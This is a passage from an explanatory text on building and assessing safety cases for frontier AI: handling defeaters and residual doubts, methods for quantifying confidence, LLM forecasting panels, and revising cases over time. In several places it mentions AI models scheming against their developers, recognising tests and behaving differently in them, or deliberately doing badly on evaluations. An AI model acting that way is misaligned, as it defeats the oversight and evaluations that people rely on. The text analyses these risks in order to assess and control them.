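For example, Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Part of the argument was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives two counter-examples that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code and lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

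Google DeepMind could reply that these were accidents, whereas its argument is about deliberate harm. The reviewers could answer that a deliberate change might pass the same controls if it looked like an ordinary mistake, which seems right. The Knight Capital example is weaker because its losses were below $1 billion, the reviewers' own threshold for severe financial harm. The CrowdStrike losses exceeded that threshold, at an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. One good counter-example is enough to sustain the defeater, so the author would have to change the argument.

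### Doubts that remain

Sometimes nobody can eliminate or further reduce a doubt. If the developer still wants to use the system, someone has to assess how likely the doubt is to be right and how much harm would follow if it were, and openly accept that risk. The doubt is then called a *residual doubt*.

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by what they concern:

- *Deductiveness doubts* concern gaps in the reasoning. For example, engineers may have designed a system to survive two faults, although a third is possible.
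- *Evidential doubts* concern small weaknesses that affect many pieces of evidence, such as errors by the people who review automatic warnings.
- *Interior doubts* concern a step in the reasoning that seems right but has an unconvincing justification. If the step itself might be wrong, the author has to fix it and cannot accept the doubt as residual.

Barrett and colleagues tentatively add *contextual doubts*, which concern matters outside the developer's control. The behaviour of attackers would be an example.

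The size of the risk a doubt poses determines what the author may do about it. A *significant* doubt is above the threshold for concern, so the author has to eliminate or mitigate it. A *minor* doubt is below the threshold by itself, but many of them might exceed it together. A doubt is *negligible* if even all the doubts of its kind would stay below the threshold together. Minor doubts are the easiest to mishandle. If an author accepts 200 independent doubts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, there is about an 18% chance that at least one is right.

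The propagation rules treat an accepted residual doubt as false, just like a refuted one. The top claim can therefore be evaluated as true even with dozens of accepted doubts beneath it. Authors should list these doubts beside the top claim, where the person who decides about deployment will see them.

The doubt about monitoring in the seven-day example could be treated this way. Barrett and colleagues expected it to survive investigation, and if it is significant, the case fails. To explore the alternative, they supposed that monitoring would eventually find any novel attack and that the only doubt was whether it would do so within a day, which they assumed was minor. An assessor would then weigh the monitoring evidence as support for eventual detection, and decide separately whether to accept the risk of late detection.

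To make that decision, experts would have to estimate how likely a novel attack is to go unnoticed for more than a day and how much harm it could do. They would need to understand such attacks to make these estimates, but Goemans and colleagues proposed monitoring because nobody yet understands them and so nobody can evaluate a system's ability to carry them out. Past attacks provide some information about detection times, but only for attacks that someone eventually detected, and most of them did not involve AI.

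Calling the doubt minor before making this estimate is also hard to justify. The argument allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. If detection took two days and the other steps took their full time, the developer would miss the limit. Cutting the revision time to three days would allow up to three for detection. Barrett and colleagues also suggest emphasizing resilience more. For instance, hospitals and power companies that can restore their systems from backups would probably lose less in an attack whose form nobody had predicted.

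Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, consider a related claim about shutting down an AI coding agent at a fictional robot manufacturer. They raise three challenges about timing: the time between detection and response, growth in capability while the claim is in force, and code already in shipped products. A faster shutdown would not address the third, because the code would still be running in customers' robots. They also want the decision-maker to record what they do not understand about the case and whether it matters. This record could show that someone has accepted a residual doubt without understanding it.

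### What to write down about each doubt

A one-line entry such as "monitoring may be too slow" gives a later reader little to work with. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers, including some on AI auditing and software documentation, and drew up 16 criteria for recording a defeater. For example, the record should include who raised the doubt, any reason for dismissing it, and what should prompt another review. They turned the criteria into a form called a *Defeater Card*, with a few basic details and six questions. The table summarises their card for the drone whose sensors can disagree about nearby aircraft.

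| Part of the card | Entry for the drone |
|---|---|
| Basic details | A doubt about the validity of evidence; version 1.0, March 2025; status "open" |
| What? | The claim that the drone reliably identifies nearby hazards. Sensor disagreement can make it switch between "avoid" and "ignore". Engineers saw this in simulated trials and then in real flights in Arizona |
| Why? | The argument assumes that the sensors make up for one another's errors, but with poor calibration the errors can reinforce each other. Severity is moderate to high |
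| Who? | People with expertise in safety assurance, machine perception and drone regulation; no automated tools |
| When? | In glare near the horizon or partial cloud; on 15% of 100 test missions; found during operational testing |
| Where? | The software that combines sensor data and estimates confidence, on daytime flights in mixed visibility |
| How? | Stop the camera from pointing too near the sun. Repeated flights support the fix, but some airframes cannot use it. The drone may still miss an aircraft, so it also needs cautious alerts and emergency landings |

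This much detail makes the answer easier to criticise, because a reviewer can see problems that a one-line entry would have hidden. Keeping the camera away from the sun should help with glare, but it does not obviously address the partial cloud, radar clutter and poor calibration also listed on the card. Delays of more than 1.5 seconds are recorded on the card as violating a two-second requirement, though a delay of 1.6 seconds would not by itself violate it.

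Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on the drone and on a molecular program, which performs logic with strands of DNA, and published twelve more cards from seven systems. They have not yet done user studies, so it is unknown whether other teams would fill in the cards as carefully or whether the cards would lead to better decisions. The cards also take time to write, so a team with a hundred doubts might reasonably write full cards for the serious ones and shorter entries for the rest.

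The answer to "When?" would probably be especially useful for the doubt about monitoring. The answer could be that staff should reopen the doubt whenever they learn of an attack that went unnoticed for more than a day.

### Deciding which doubt to investigate first

Although Assurance 2.0 requires an answer to every doubt before deployment, the order of investigation matters because finding a fatal problem early saves work. If the system is already in use, it also shortens the time that people are exposed to the danger.

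Barrett and colleagues would start with doubts about the reasoning, because these threaten the soundness of the argument. Next come doubts that would require the widest changes if sustained, since such changes can make earlier work on other parts of the case useless. The team ranks the remaining doubts with a score:

score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

Here "probability" is the chance that investigators will sustain the doubt, "impact" is how much refuting it would raise confidence in the claim, and "effort" is the work required, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ let a team decide how much each factor matters. Barrett and colleagues set all the weights to 1 and invented the other values to compare two doubts about the seven-day claim:

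- Monitoring may be too slow: (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38
- Managers may resist a shutdown: (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85

The team would therefore investigate monitoring first. Impact hardly affects the result, because without it the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81. Barrett and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the ranking is to the weights.

The ranking also depends on how the team classifies the doubts before calculating any scores. Barrett and colleagues treat the doubt about managers as an attack on a side-claim. It would be equally correct to count it as an attack on an inference, and the team would then investigate it first, whatever its score.

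In an experiment on the original cyber template, Barrett and colleagues obtained probabilities by having 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, play experts and estimate how likely each defeater was to hold up. The average was 71% for the doubt that cyber risks might outpace monitoring, 67% for the doubt that developers have incentives to avoid shutdowns, and only 19% for the doubt that models might scheme to get round fine-tuning. Ten repetitions gave similar figures, so the procedure is repeatable, but the figures could still be inaccurate because instances of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. The model's knowledge also ended in October 2023, so the low figure for scheming does not reflect later evidence that models recognise tests.

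### Whether a refuted doubt adds confidence

According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), supporters of eliminative argumentation believe that removing doubts increases confidence in the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues instead treat a refuted doubt, or defeater, as though it had never existed, so refuting it leaves the original case "unscathed" but no stronger.

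According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a case gains claims and evidence as its authors address defeaters. This suggests a position in between, in which the new evidence raises confidence and the defeater is only the reason for collecting it. Barrett and colleagues call the question open and say they are agnostic, but their priority score treats refuting a defeater as raising confidence above its level with no defeaters. In their example, confidence in the seven-day claim is 0.17 with no defeaters and rises to 0.25 when the doubt about monitoring is refuted.

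Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Under the three-valued rules, a claim that is already true cannot become more true, but a reviewer's degree of belief in it can still rise, depending on whether the reviewer had already allowed for the doubt.

Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident that staff can take the system offline within a day. Her remaining 20% includes 5 percentage points for the possibility that getting approval would take too long. If an investigation rules this out, her confidence should rise to 0.80 / 0.95, or about 84%. Now suppose she had reached 80% without thinking about approval. Learning of the problem, and giving it a 5% chance of being real, would lower her confidence to 76%, and refuting it would bring her back to 80%. Refuting a doubt therefore raises a reviewer's confidence above its starting level only if she had already allowed for that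 doubt.

Refuting a far-fetched doubt should barely change a reviewer's confidence. If she is 80% confident in a claim and attributes only 0.1 percentage points of the remaining 20% to that doubt, refuting it would raise her confidence to 80.08%. Goodenough and colleagues might reject this framing, but their method counts eliminated doubts, so it gives the same credit for eliminating a far-fetched doubt as for eliminating a serious one.

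### When to stop

Authors can also use indefeasibility, the standard for ending the search for doubts, to judge when they have answered enough of them. Bloomfield and Rushby let authors consciously accept some doubts, provided that the assessors are confident that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision.

The idea of indefeasibility comes from a philosophical puzzle about beliefs that are true by luck. Someone who looks at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to show the right time has a true belief about the time, but learning that the clock had stopped would remove her reason for holding it. Philosophers use indefeasibility as a test of knowledge, but Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* uses it as a test of justification, because establishing truth would require omniscience. A safety case for an unsafe system can therefore meet the criterion if nobody could reasonably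 have thought of the fact that makes the system unsafe.

Rushby also mentions the problem that new information can be false. A convincing but false rumour that staff had forged the rehearsal logs would make a reasonable reader lose confidence, even though the logs were sound. If such falsehoods counted against a case, almost no case would pass, because someone can nearly always imagine one. Restricting the criterion to "credible" doubts avoids this, but then someone has to judge what is credible. If that person wrote the case, the stopping rule depends on the same judgement that the search for defeaters was meant to check.

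The criterion is especially hard to meet for frontier AI because credible information that would change the decision is easy to imagine. For example, someone might discover a prompting method that brings out an ability the tests missed. An author could accept this as a residual doubt, but would then have to estimate the risk from an unknown method, which is much like estimating the risk from an unknown attack. The estimate is easier if the claim expires after a few months, because there is less time for such a discovery.

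### Spotting a selective record

The rules give authors a reason to leave out difficult doubts. Any open doubt blocks the top claim, but Bloomfield and colleagues treat an argument step as sound unless someone attaches a defeater to it. A step that nobody has examined then looks the same as one that needed no correction. Their software can also report how many defeaters the developers examined, as a sign of diligence, which invites defeater hacking. The record may also be selective without anyone intending it, if people find it more natural to write down a doubt when they already know the answer.

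A reviewer can first check whether the recorded doubts changed the argument or the system. If an author lists forty doubts about a new kind of system and none led to a change, either the first draft was remarkably good or the doubts were easy to answer. If a doubt and its refutation have the same date, the author may have had the answer before writing down the doubt. The reviewer should also check which parts of the argument the doubts cover, and be suspicious if, for example, twenty are about test scores and none are about whether managers would approve a shutdown.

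*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers work out for themselves how the system could cause harm, then examine where their list differs from the developer's. Its reviewers thought Google DeepMind had been unusually explicit about some of the possible defeaters of its case. They still found that the claim about human oversight rested on little more than an intuitive analogy. There is no sign that Google DeepMind hid this weakness, but its fairly candid list of defeaters did not resolve it.

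Gohar and colleagues suggest formal criteria for completeness, assessments by outsiders, and automatic searches of logs and failure histories. Logs are useful because the safety case's author usually did not choose their contents. If the monitoring log contains three attacks that staff noticed late, but the list of doubts omits late detection, the reviewer should ask why.

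## Judging confidence in the whole argument

Once the author has answered or openly accepted every recorded doubt, someone has to judge the argument as a whole. An argument is either sound or not, but how confident a reader should be in its top claim is a matter of degree. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if an author lowers the threshold for evidence and then collects less of it, the case stays sound, but readers would be less confident in its conclusion. A reader can also be confident without a sound argument. A director who has worked with the operations team for years might be 95% sure that the team could shut the system down in a day, even if the written argument has a gap.

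Confidence in a claim also differs from any probability stated in the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting. If a forecaster says that tomorrow will be sunny, and such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, then 95% is the level of confidence in the forecast, not part of the forecast. Similarly, an assessor might be 80% confident that the yearly chance of a serious cyberattack is at most 1%.

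### Combining the doubts

Suppose a claim C depends on sub-claims S₁ to Sₙ and a side-claim W. If the argument is valid and all these premises are true, C is true. The probability of C is therefore at least the probability that all the premises are true. It could be higher, because C might be true for some other reason, but most calculations ignore this.

The probability that two premises A and B are both true is P(A) × P(B|A). If they are independent, learning A does not change the probability of B, so this becomes P(A) × P(B). Repeating the step for every premise gives the *product rule*:

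P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ)

The *sum of doubts* does not need independence. The doubt about a premise is one minus its probability.

1. The argument fails if at least one premise is false.
2. The probability of this is at most the sum of the doubts, because adding them counts any overlap more than once.
3. Therefore P(C) ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts).

For the seven-day argument, Barrett and colleagues invented probabilities of 0.6 that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, 0.9 that staff revise the safety case within five days, and 0.8 that they take the system offline within one day. If the side-claims are certain, the product is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432. The doubts are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.7, so the lower bound on confidence is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

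To see why these results differ, imagine 100 developers in this position. Detection is too slow at 40 of them, revision at 10 and shutdown at 20. If no developer has more than one of these problems, the argument fails for 70 and succeeds for 30. If the problems occur independently, it succeeds for about 43. If they overlap as much as possible, the 40 developers with slow detection include all those with slow revision or shutdown, and the argument succeeds for 60.

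The bound therefore holds however the failures are related, and it is exact when no two can happen together. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly state that it is exact when the failures are independent. Independent failures sometimes coincide, and the sum counts those cases twice.

In this example, the right figure is probably somewhat above 0.432. The same budget and people may support all three activities, as Barrett and colleagues mention, so a developer that is bad at one is more likely to be bad at the others. But the argument cannot justify more than 0.6, the confidence in its weakest premise.

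Uncertain side-claims greatly lower the results. Barrett and colleagues gave the four side-claims values between 0.7 and 0.9, which reduces the product to 0.17. The doubts then add up to 1.5, so the bound is −0.5 and provides no information.

### Why long arguments score badly

Barrett and colleagues also worked backwards from the confidence that a decision-maker might want. The seven-day argument has seven components that need a probability: three sub-claims, a side-claim about the evidence for each, and the side-claim about delays. If all seven have the same probability p, then 95% confidence in the conclusion requires:

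- Product rule: p⁷ = 0.95, so p is about 0.9927
- Sum of doubts: 7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p is about 0.9929

Either way, each component needs about 99.3% confidence, which Barrett and colleagues think would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of them. One component depends on whether executives would take a profitable product offline, and it is hard to be 99.3% sure of that.

With 100 components, each would need about 99.95% confidence. Arguments of that size are ordinary. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, found an average of 110 pieces of evidence and 144 claims in six published arguments. Small errors in judgement also matter more at this size. Few experts could tell whether a claim deserves 99.95% or 99.5%, but 99.5% for each of 100 components would give a product of only 61%.

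An author can raise the result under either rule by leaving out a doubtful side-claim, so a careless case may score higher than a thorough one. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore let assessors multiply the result of a step by a factor for the strength of its reasoning. In their example, a standard for aircraft software lets developers of less critical software argue directly from the code to the high-level requirements, but requires low-level requirements in between when the software is more critical. The longer argument has more premises, but engineers trust two short steps more than one long one. A factor can account for this, though an assessor who dislikes a low result can also use it to raise the result.

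If these calculations produce such low confidence, it may seem puzzling that aircraft are so safe. Part of the explanation is that the rules ignore much of what makes an aircraft safe, such as duplicate systems that mask one another's small errors. Bloomfield and Rushby also show that moderate confidence can be enough if the claim is strong. Let c be the confidence that a system has no fault that could cause a critical failure, and let f be the chance that a faulty system fails on any one flight. The probability of n flights without a critical failure is:

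c + (1 − c) × (1 − f)ⁿ

If c, the confidence that a system has no dangerous faults, is 0.9, the probability that it never fails because of such a fault is at least 0.9, however many flights there are. This is because a system without these faults cannot fail in this way. Flight tests and early service then provide evidence about the remaining 10% chance that the system does have a dangerous fault. This reasoning is much less useful for a general-purpose language model, since nobody could credibly be 90% confident that it has no dangerous fault. It might work for a simple component, such as the switch that disconnects the model's servers.

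### Adding a second line of argument

A safety case sometimes has two arguments for the same claim, either of which would be enough. If each fails 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time, so confidence in the claim is 99%. Building two such arguments is much easier than raising confidence in a single argument from 90% to 99%.

The benefit is much smaller if the arguments share an assumption. Suppose half of each argument's failures come from one shared assumption being false:

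1. The assumption is false 5% of the time, and both arguments then fail.
2. When it is true, each argument still fails 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%, of the time.
3. If these other failures are independent, both arguments fail for separate reasons 0.95 × 0.053² of the time, or about 0.26%.
4. The total chance that both fail is about 5.3%, so confidence is about 94.7%.

A third or fourth argument with the same assumption could never raise confidence above 95%, so the author would do better to investigate the assumption. In an AI safety case, for example, a low score on hacking exercises and an absence of sabotage in simulated work could both mislead for the same reason, if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

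Barrett and colleagues suggest that the developer in the seven-day argument could improve detection by using two sources of information: dark-web chat groups and intelligence shared by companies' security teams. If each source had an independent 0.6 chance of being sufficient, confidence in the detection claim would rise to 0.84, and the product for the whole argument would rise from 0.432 to about 0.60. The gain would be smaller if a careful attacker could avoid both sources.

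In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) base a new method on such distinctions. They no longer recommend the product rule or the sum of doubts for general use, because these rules always give very low confidence in the top claim and take little account of the argument's structure. They recommend that assessors choose a formula according to how the sub-claims are related. The older rules can still be appropriate where every stage has to succeed, as in the seven-day argument.

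When independent sub-claims address the same concern in different ways, the new method multiplies the doubts. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, assessors are 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, and 90% confident from an analysis of the code. The doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. But the assessors are only 90% confident in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, so the final confidence is 0.9 × 99.5%, or about 89.5%.

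This result is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which seems wrong, because the assessors still have the test results if the methods turn out not to be independent. Using 95% confidence for that case gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%. A side-claim about independence therefore needs different treatment from a side-claim whose failure would make the evidence worthless.

When sub-claims cover separate situations, confidence in them can be combined as a weighted average. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, with confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% that the system can handle each. The weighted average is 90.5%. An average makes sense if only one of these situations will arise and nobody knows which, but a model with millions of users will probably meet all of them. If the top claim requires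 the system to handle all three, the product rule gives 68%.

### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* can represent shared causes directly. It is a diagram of uncertain statements, with arrows from each statement to those that depend on it. For every statement, the assessor supplies a table giving its probability for each combination of truth values of the statements it depends on. Software then calculates the other probabilities using the rules of probability.

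Suppose that revising the safety case and shutting the system down both depend on whether senior managers support the emergency response. The probability that they do is 0.8.

| | Managers support it | Managers do not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff revise the case in time | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Staff shut the system down in time | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The overall probabilities are the same as before. If the two activities are independent once the managers' attitude is known, the chance that both succeed is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.75, compared with 0.72 under the product rule. If detection is still independent and its probability is still 0.6, confidence in the whole argument rises slightly, from 0.432 to 0.45.

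A network can also be useful when new information arrives. Suppose that in an unannounced exercise staff fail to shut the system down in time, and the assessor counts this as the kind of failure in the table. The probability that managers support the response falls from 0.8 to 0.2, because shutdown rarely fails when they do. The probability that staff would revise the case in time then falls from 0.90 to 0.75, although nobody has tested revision. Under the product rule, the failed shutdown would not change the probability for revision.

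The disadvantage is that the assessor must make many judgements. A claim that depends on ten others needs a table with 1,024 rows. Many methods therefore use a shortcut such as *noisy-AND*, in which the assessor says how much each sub-claim, if false, would reduce belief in the main claim, and how much doubt would remain if all the sub-claims were true. This takes about one number per sub-claim, but it restricts which relationships the network can represent.

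### Separating disbelief from ignorance

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced, or that there is hardly any evidence. *Dempster-Shafer theory*, which Arthur Dempster introduced in 1967 and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976, distinguishes these cases. An assessor divides a total of 1 among belief that a claim is true, belief that it is false, and an uncommitted remainder. A common reason for using the theory, given in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015), is that ordinary probability does not distinguish uncertainty about chance events from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

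Suppose the assessor's belief in the three sub-claims of the seven-day argument is 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, as before, and the belief that they are false is 0.2, 0 and 0.05. A claim's *plausibility*, the highest probability it could have, is one minus the belief that it is false. If the sub-claims are independent, the belief that all three are true is still 0.432, and the plausibility is 0.8 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.76. The wide gap between these figures shows that much of the doubt comes from missing information, so the developer might reduce it by investigating. When the doubt comes from belief that a claim is false, the developer more often needs to change the system.

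Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use a related method called *subjective logic*. It can calculate the three parts from r favourable and s unfavourable observations:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no observations, uncertainty is 1. With 49 successes and 49 failures, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. A single probability would probably be 0.5 in both cases. The difference from Bayesian methods is partly presentation, since each set of belief, disbelief and uncertainty values corresponds to a standard probability distribution, which is flat when there is little evidence and narrow when there is a lot.

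Herd and colleagues also give different rules for combining independent and dependent opinions. Suppose two reviewers each study eight successful shutdown rehearsals, which gives each reviewer a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. If they studied different rehearsals, there are 16 successes and the combined belief rises to 0.89. If they read the same log, there are still only eight successes, and the rule for dependent opinions averages the two, leaving belief at 0.8. The assessor has to know which situation applies, because software cannot determine this from the scores.

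| Method | Input for the seven-day argument | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | A probability for each sub-claim | 0.43 |
| Sum of doubts | The same | At least 0.30 |
| Bayesian network | Also the chance of management support and its effects | 0.45 |
| Dempster-Shafer | Belief and disbelief for each sub-claim | Between 0.43 and 0.76 |

The more elaborate methods can express more, but the answer still depends mainly on the invented 0.6 for detection. They also take longer. Diemert and Weber estimate that an argument of about 350 nodes would take 14 hours with one Bayesian method, 26 with one based on Dempster-Shafer theory and 13 with their own method, Certus. These estimates come from a model that assumes five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about an argument step. Five minutes is hardly enough to judge whether an AI model deliberately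 did badly on a test, though it may be enough to check whether someone approved a document.

### Whether to trust the numbers

Graydon and Holloway (2016), two NASA researchers, examined 12 proposed methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian networks, five used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, and two used other approaches. When Graydon and Holloway changed details of the inventors' published examples, all 12 methods gave implausible results. They also knew of little evidence that any method would give trustworthy results in practice. Inventors usually presented one example with a reasonable answer, without running a controlled experiment or comparing their results with historical cases.

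A formula can overstate confidence in the whole argument. Suppose a case covers 20 equally weighted hazards, and confidence is 99% for 19 of them and zero for the last. The weighted average is 94%, although nobody has shown that the system can handle the last hazard.

Practitioners have similar reservations. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on assurance cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, and five had no clear opinion. Some doubted that a single number could represent the qualitative information in a piece of evidence. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful probabilities. The sample is small, and few of the 19 named a specific quantitative method they knew for gaining confidence, so the interviews are better evidence that these methods are unpopular than that they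 don't work.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the methods Graydon and Holloway criticised use the same calculation to judge both soundness and confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby would calculate a number only after establishing soundness. In the example with 20 hazards, the claim about the last one is unsupported, so the argument is unsound and they would not report the 94%. In their 2025 report, they argue that their new method avoids the published counterexamples. This is a good answer to the most obvious failures, but nobody has yet shown that cases with higher scores turn out to be safer.

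They also recommend using the numbers mainly for comparison. Assessors can use them to judge which part of an argument is weakest, or whether another test is worth running, without trusting the absolute figures. In the seven-day argument, raising the probability of timely detection by 0.1 would increase the product from 0.432 to 0.504, while the same improvement in revision would increase it only to 0.48. This suggests working on detection first. But the sum of doubts falls by 0.1 in either case, so even a comparison can depend on the formula. An assessor should probably act on a ranking only if it holds under a different formula and reasonable changes to the inputs.

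### Asking language models for the probabilities

All these methods need probabilities as inputs. The *Delphi method* is a common way to get them from experts. Each expert gives an estimate separately, sees a summary of the group's estimates, and may then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues lacked the time and access to recruit human experts, so they tried the method with the 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini that later estimated probabilities for their cyber defeaters.

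They assigned the instances 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a futurist focused on technology, and set the model to give varied answers. Each instance estimated the probability of an event. If the standard deviation of the estimates was 10 percentage points or more, the instances received a summary and estimated again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to instances whose answers changed little between rounds.

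Barrett and colleagues first tested the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting community. All the questions came from after the end of the model's training data, and their outcomes were known. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the human forecasters and better *calibrated*, which means that events given a probability of 70%, for example, happened closer to 70% of the time. This was despite the humans' advantage of having more than six months of additional news for some forecasts. The panel tended to be wrong more often when its instances disagreed more, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

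A forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If 40% of the events happened, a forecaster who answered "40%" to every question would be perfectly calibrated. This is a concern here because the panel preferred moderate probabilities.

The results for the safety case add to the doubt about the panel's estimates. Seven of the eight estimates for the cyber defeaters were between 62% and 73%, and only the estimate for scheming was clearly lower. The defeaters concerned quite different things, including secret attacks, pressure on evaluators and the data available to attackers. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation for each estimate was between 4 and 7 percentage points, so the differences between the seven were barely larger than the variation between runs.

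An outside reviewer can rerun a repeatable procedure to check that the developer reported it honestly. The figures can still be inaccurate, because instances of one model tend to share its mistakes, and giving more weight to steady answers could favour an instance that is consistently wrong.

Newer models may well forecast better, and Barrett and colleagues expect that mixed panels of people and models would do better than their own panel. Assessors could test any panel by scoring its forecasts on questions that resemble those in the safety case and can be answered within months, such as whether staff will pass the next unannounced rehearsal or whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within ten hours. A panel's record on such questions would be more relevant than its record on general news.

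### Reporting confidence to a decision-maker

The person who decides about deployment may have little technical background and little time. A figure of 43.2% would look more precise to that person than it is, because it comes from three invented or estimated inputs and an assumption of independence. Words alone can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and that this misunderstanding contributed to the invasion's failure. They contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

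A rounded range, given with the main reason for doubt, therefore seems best. For the simplified seven-day argument, an assessor could write: "We think this argument has a 30% to 60% chance of holding. The main weakness is slow detection. These figures are expert judgements that nobody has checked against real attacks." The range covers every way the three failures could be related, but not errors in the inputs. If experts disagree about whether to give detection 0.6 or 0.3, the report should include the results for both.

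Barrett and colleagues recommend a chart that rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the degree of expert agreement separately from the numerical confidence. Agreement should count as high only if it includes people with different incentives, such as the developer and a regulator. In their example the numerical confidence is low, and they think the decision-maker would be right to ask why. The separate ratings would help answer that question. Low confidence in a long, careful argument may partly reflect its length, but the same figure for a short argument with poor evidence is more worrying.

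The report should also explain what could happen if the claim is false. Suppose assessors are 80% confident that the yearly chance of a serious attack is at most 1%. If the chance is 2% when that claim is false, the overall chance is at most 1.2%. If it is 50% when the claim is false, the overall chance could be nearly 11%. Confidence of 80% may therefore be acceptable in the first case and alarming in the second, but a decision-maker who sees only that figure cannot tell which case applies.

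How assessors phrase a risk affects how readers react to it. Patients are more willing to take a drug when they hear that 90% of people have no side effects than when they hear that 10% do. Barrett and colleagues recommend the negative wording for this reason, though giving both would be less likely to sway the reader. They also suggest testing reports on their intended readers, with someone other than the author collecting the responses. For example, the tester could ask several directors to read the same report and write down how likely they think serious harm is. If their answers range from 1% to 40%, the author needs to rewrite the report.

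## Revising the case as the system and the evidence change

An assessor who gives the seven-day argument a 30% to 60% chance of holding is judging a particular model, team and set of servers. If the developer retrains the model, or half the operations team leaves, the estimate may no longer apply. The author therefore has to decide in advance which changes should reopen the safety case, how to detect them, and what should happen to the system in the meantime.

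### What can make a good case false

The table lists the main kinds of change, with examples for an inability case about cyberattacks.

| Change | Example | What it could undermine |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The developer trains the model further on computer code | Scores on vulnerability-finding exercises |
| New tools or prompts | The model can now run programs and search the internet | The side-claim that the test set-up resembled real use |
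| New users | A service for registered businesses opens to the public | The estimate of how many people would attempt an attack |
| Better elicitation | A researcher finds a prompting method that doubles the model's scores | The side-claim that evaluators brought out its full ability |
| New attacks | Criminals invent a method that no exercise covers | The list of risk models |
| An incident | The model enters a system without permission | Any claim that the incident contradicts |
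| A changed assumption about the world | Hospitals stop keeping offline backups | The estimate of harm from a successful attack |

In the last five rows, the model and its software can stay the same, so a developer that reviews its safety case only when it releases a new version would miss all five.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on a language model that another company maintains and can update without notice. Their case study is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. If such a system's model changed halfway through a round of bids, the earlier test results would describe a different model from the one assessing the later bids. The system's owner could pay for a fixed version of the model, or run the same few hundred test questions every morning and look for changes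 in the answers.

The developer's response also depends on whether a claim has become false or was false all along. If hospitals stop keeping backups in June, the estimate of harm was right until then. But if a researcher discovers a prompting method in June that reveals a hidden ability, the model has had that ability since its release, and an attacker may have found the method first. The developer then has to search old logs for misuse as well as revise the safety case.

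### From static to dynamic safety cases

Engineers have traditionally written a safety case to get a system approved, and expected the argument to change little afterwards. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) summarise the attitude behind this as the view that if experience in operation forces a change to the argument, the argument was invalid to begin with. That is often true, but it makes every revision look like an admission of failure, so authors have a reason to avoid revising. Most arguments about frontier AI depend heavily on what tests failed to find, so their authors should expect to revise them.

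Revising a safety case was also hard work. According to *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, standards required operators to keep their safety cases up to date but offered little advice on how. One change could require many others (a "ripple effect"), and someone had to find them all in poorly structured documents.

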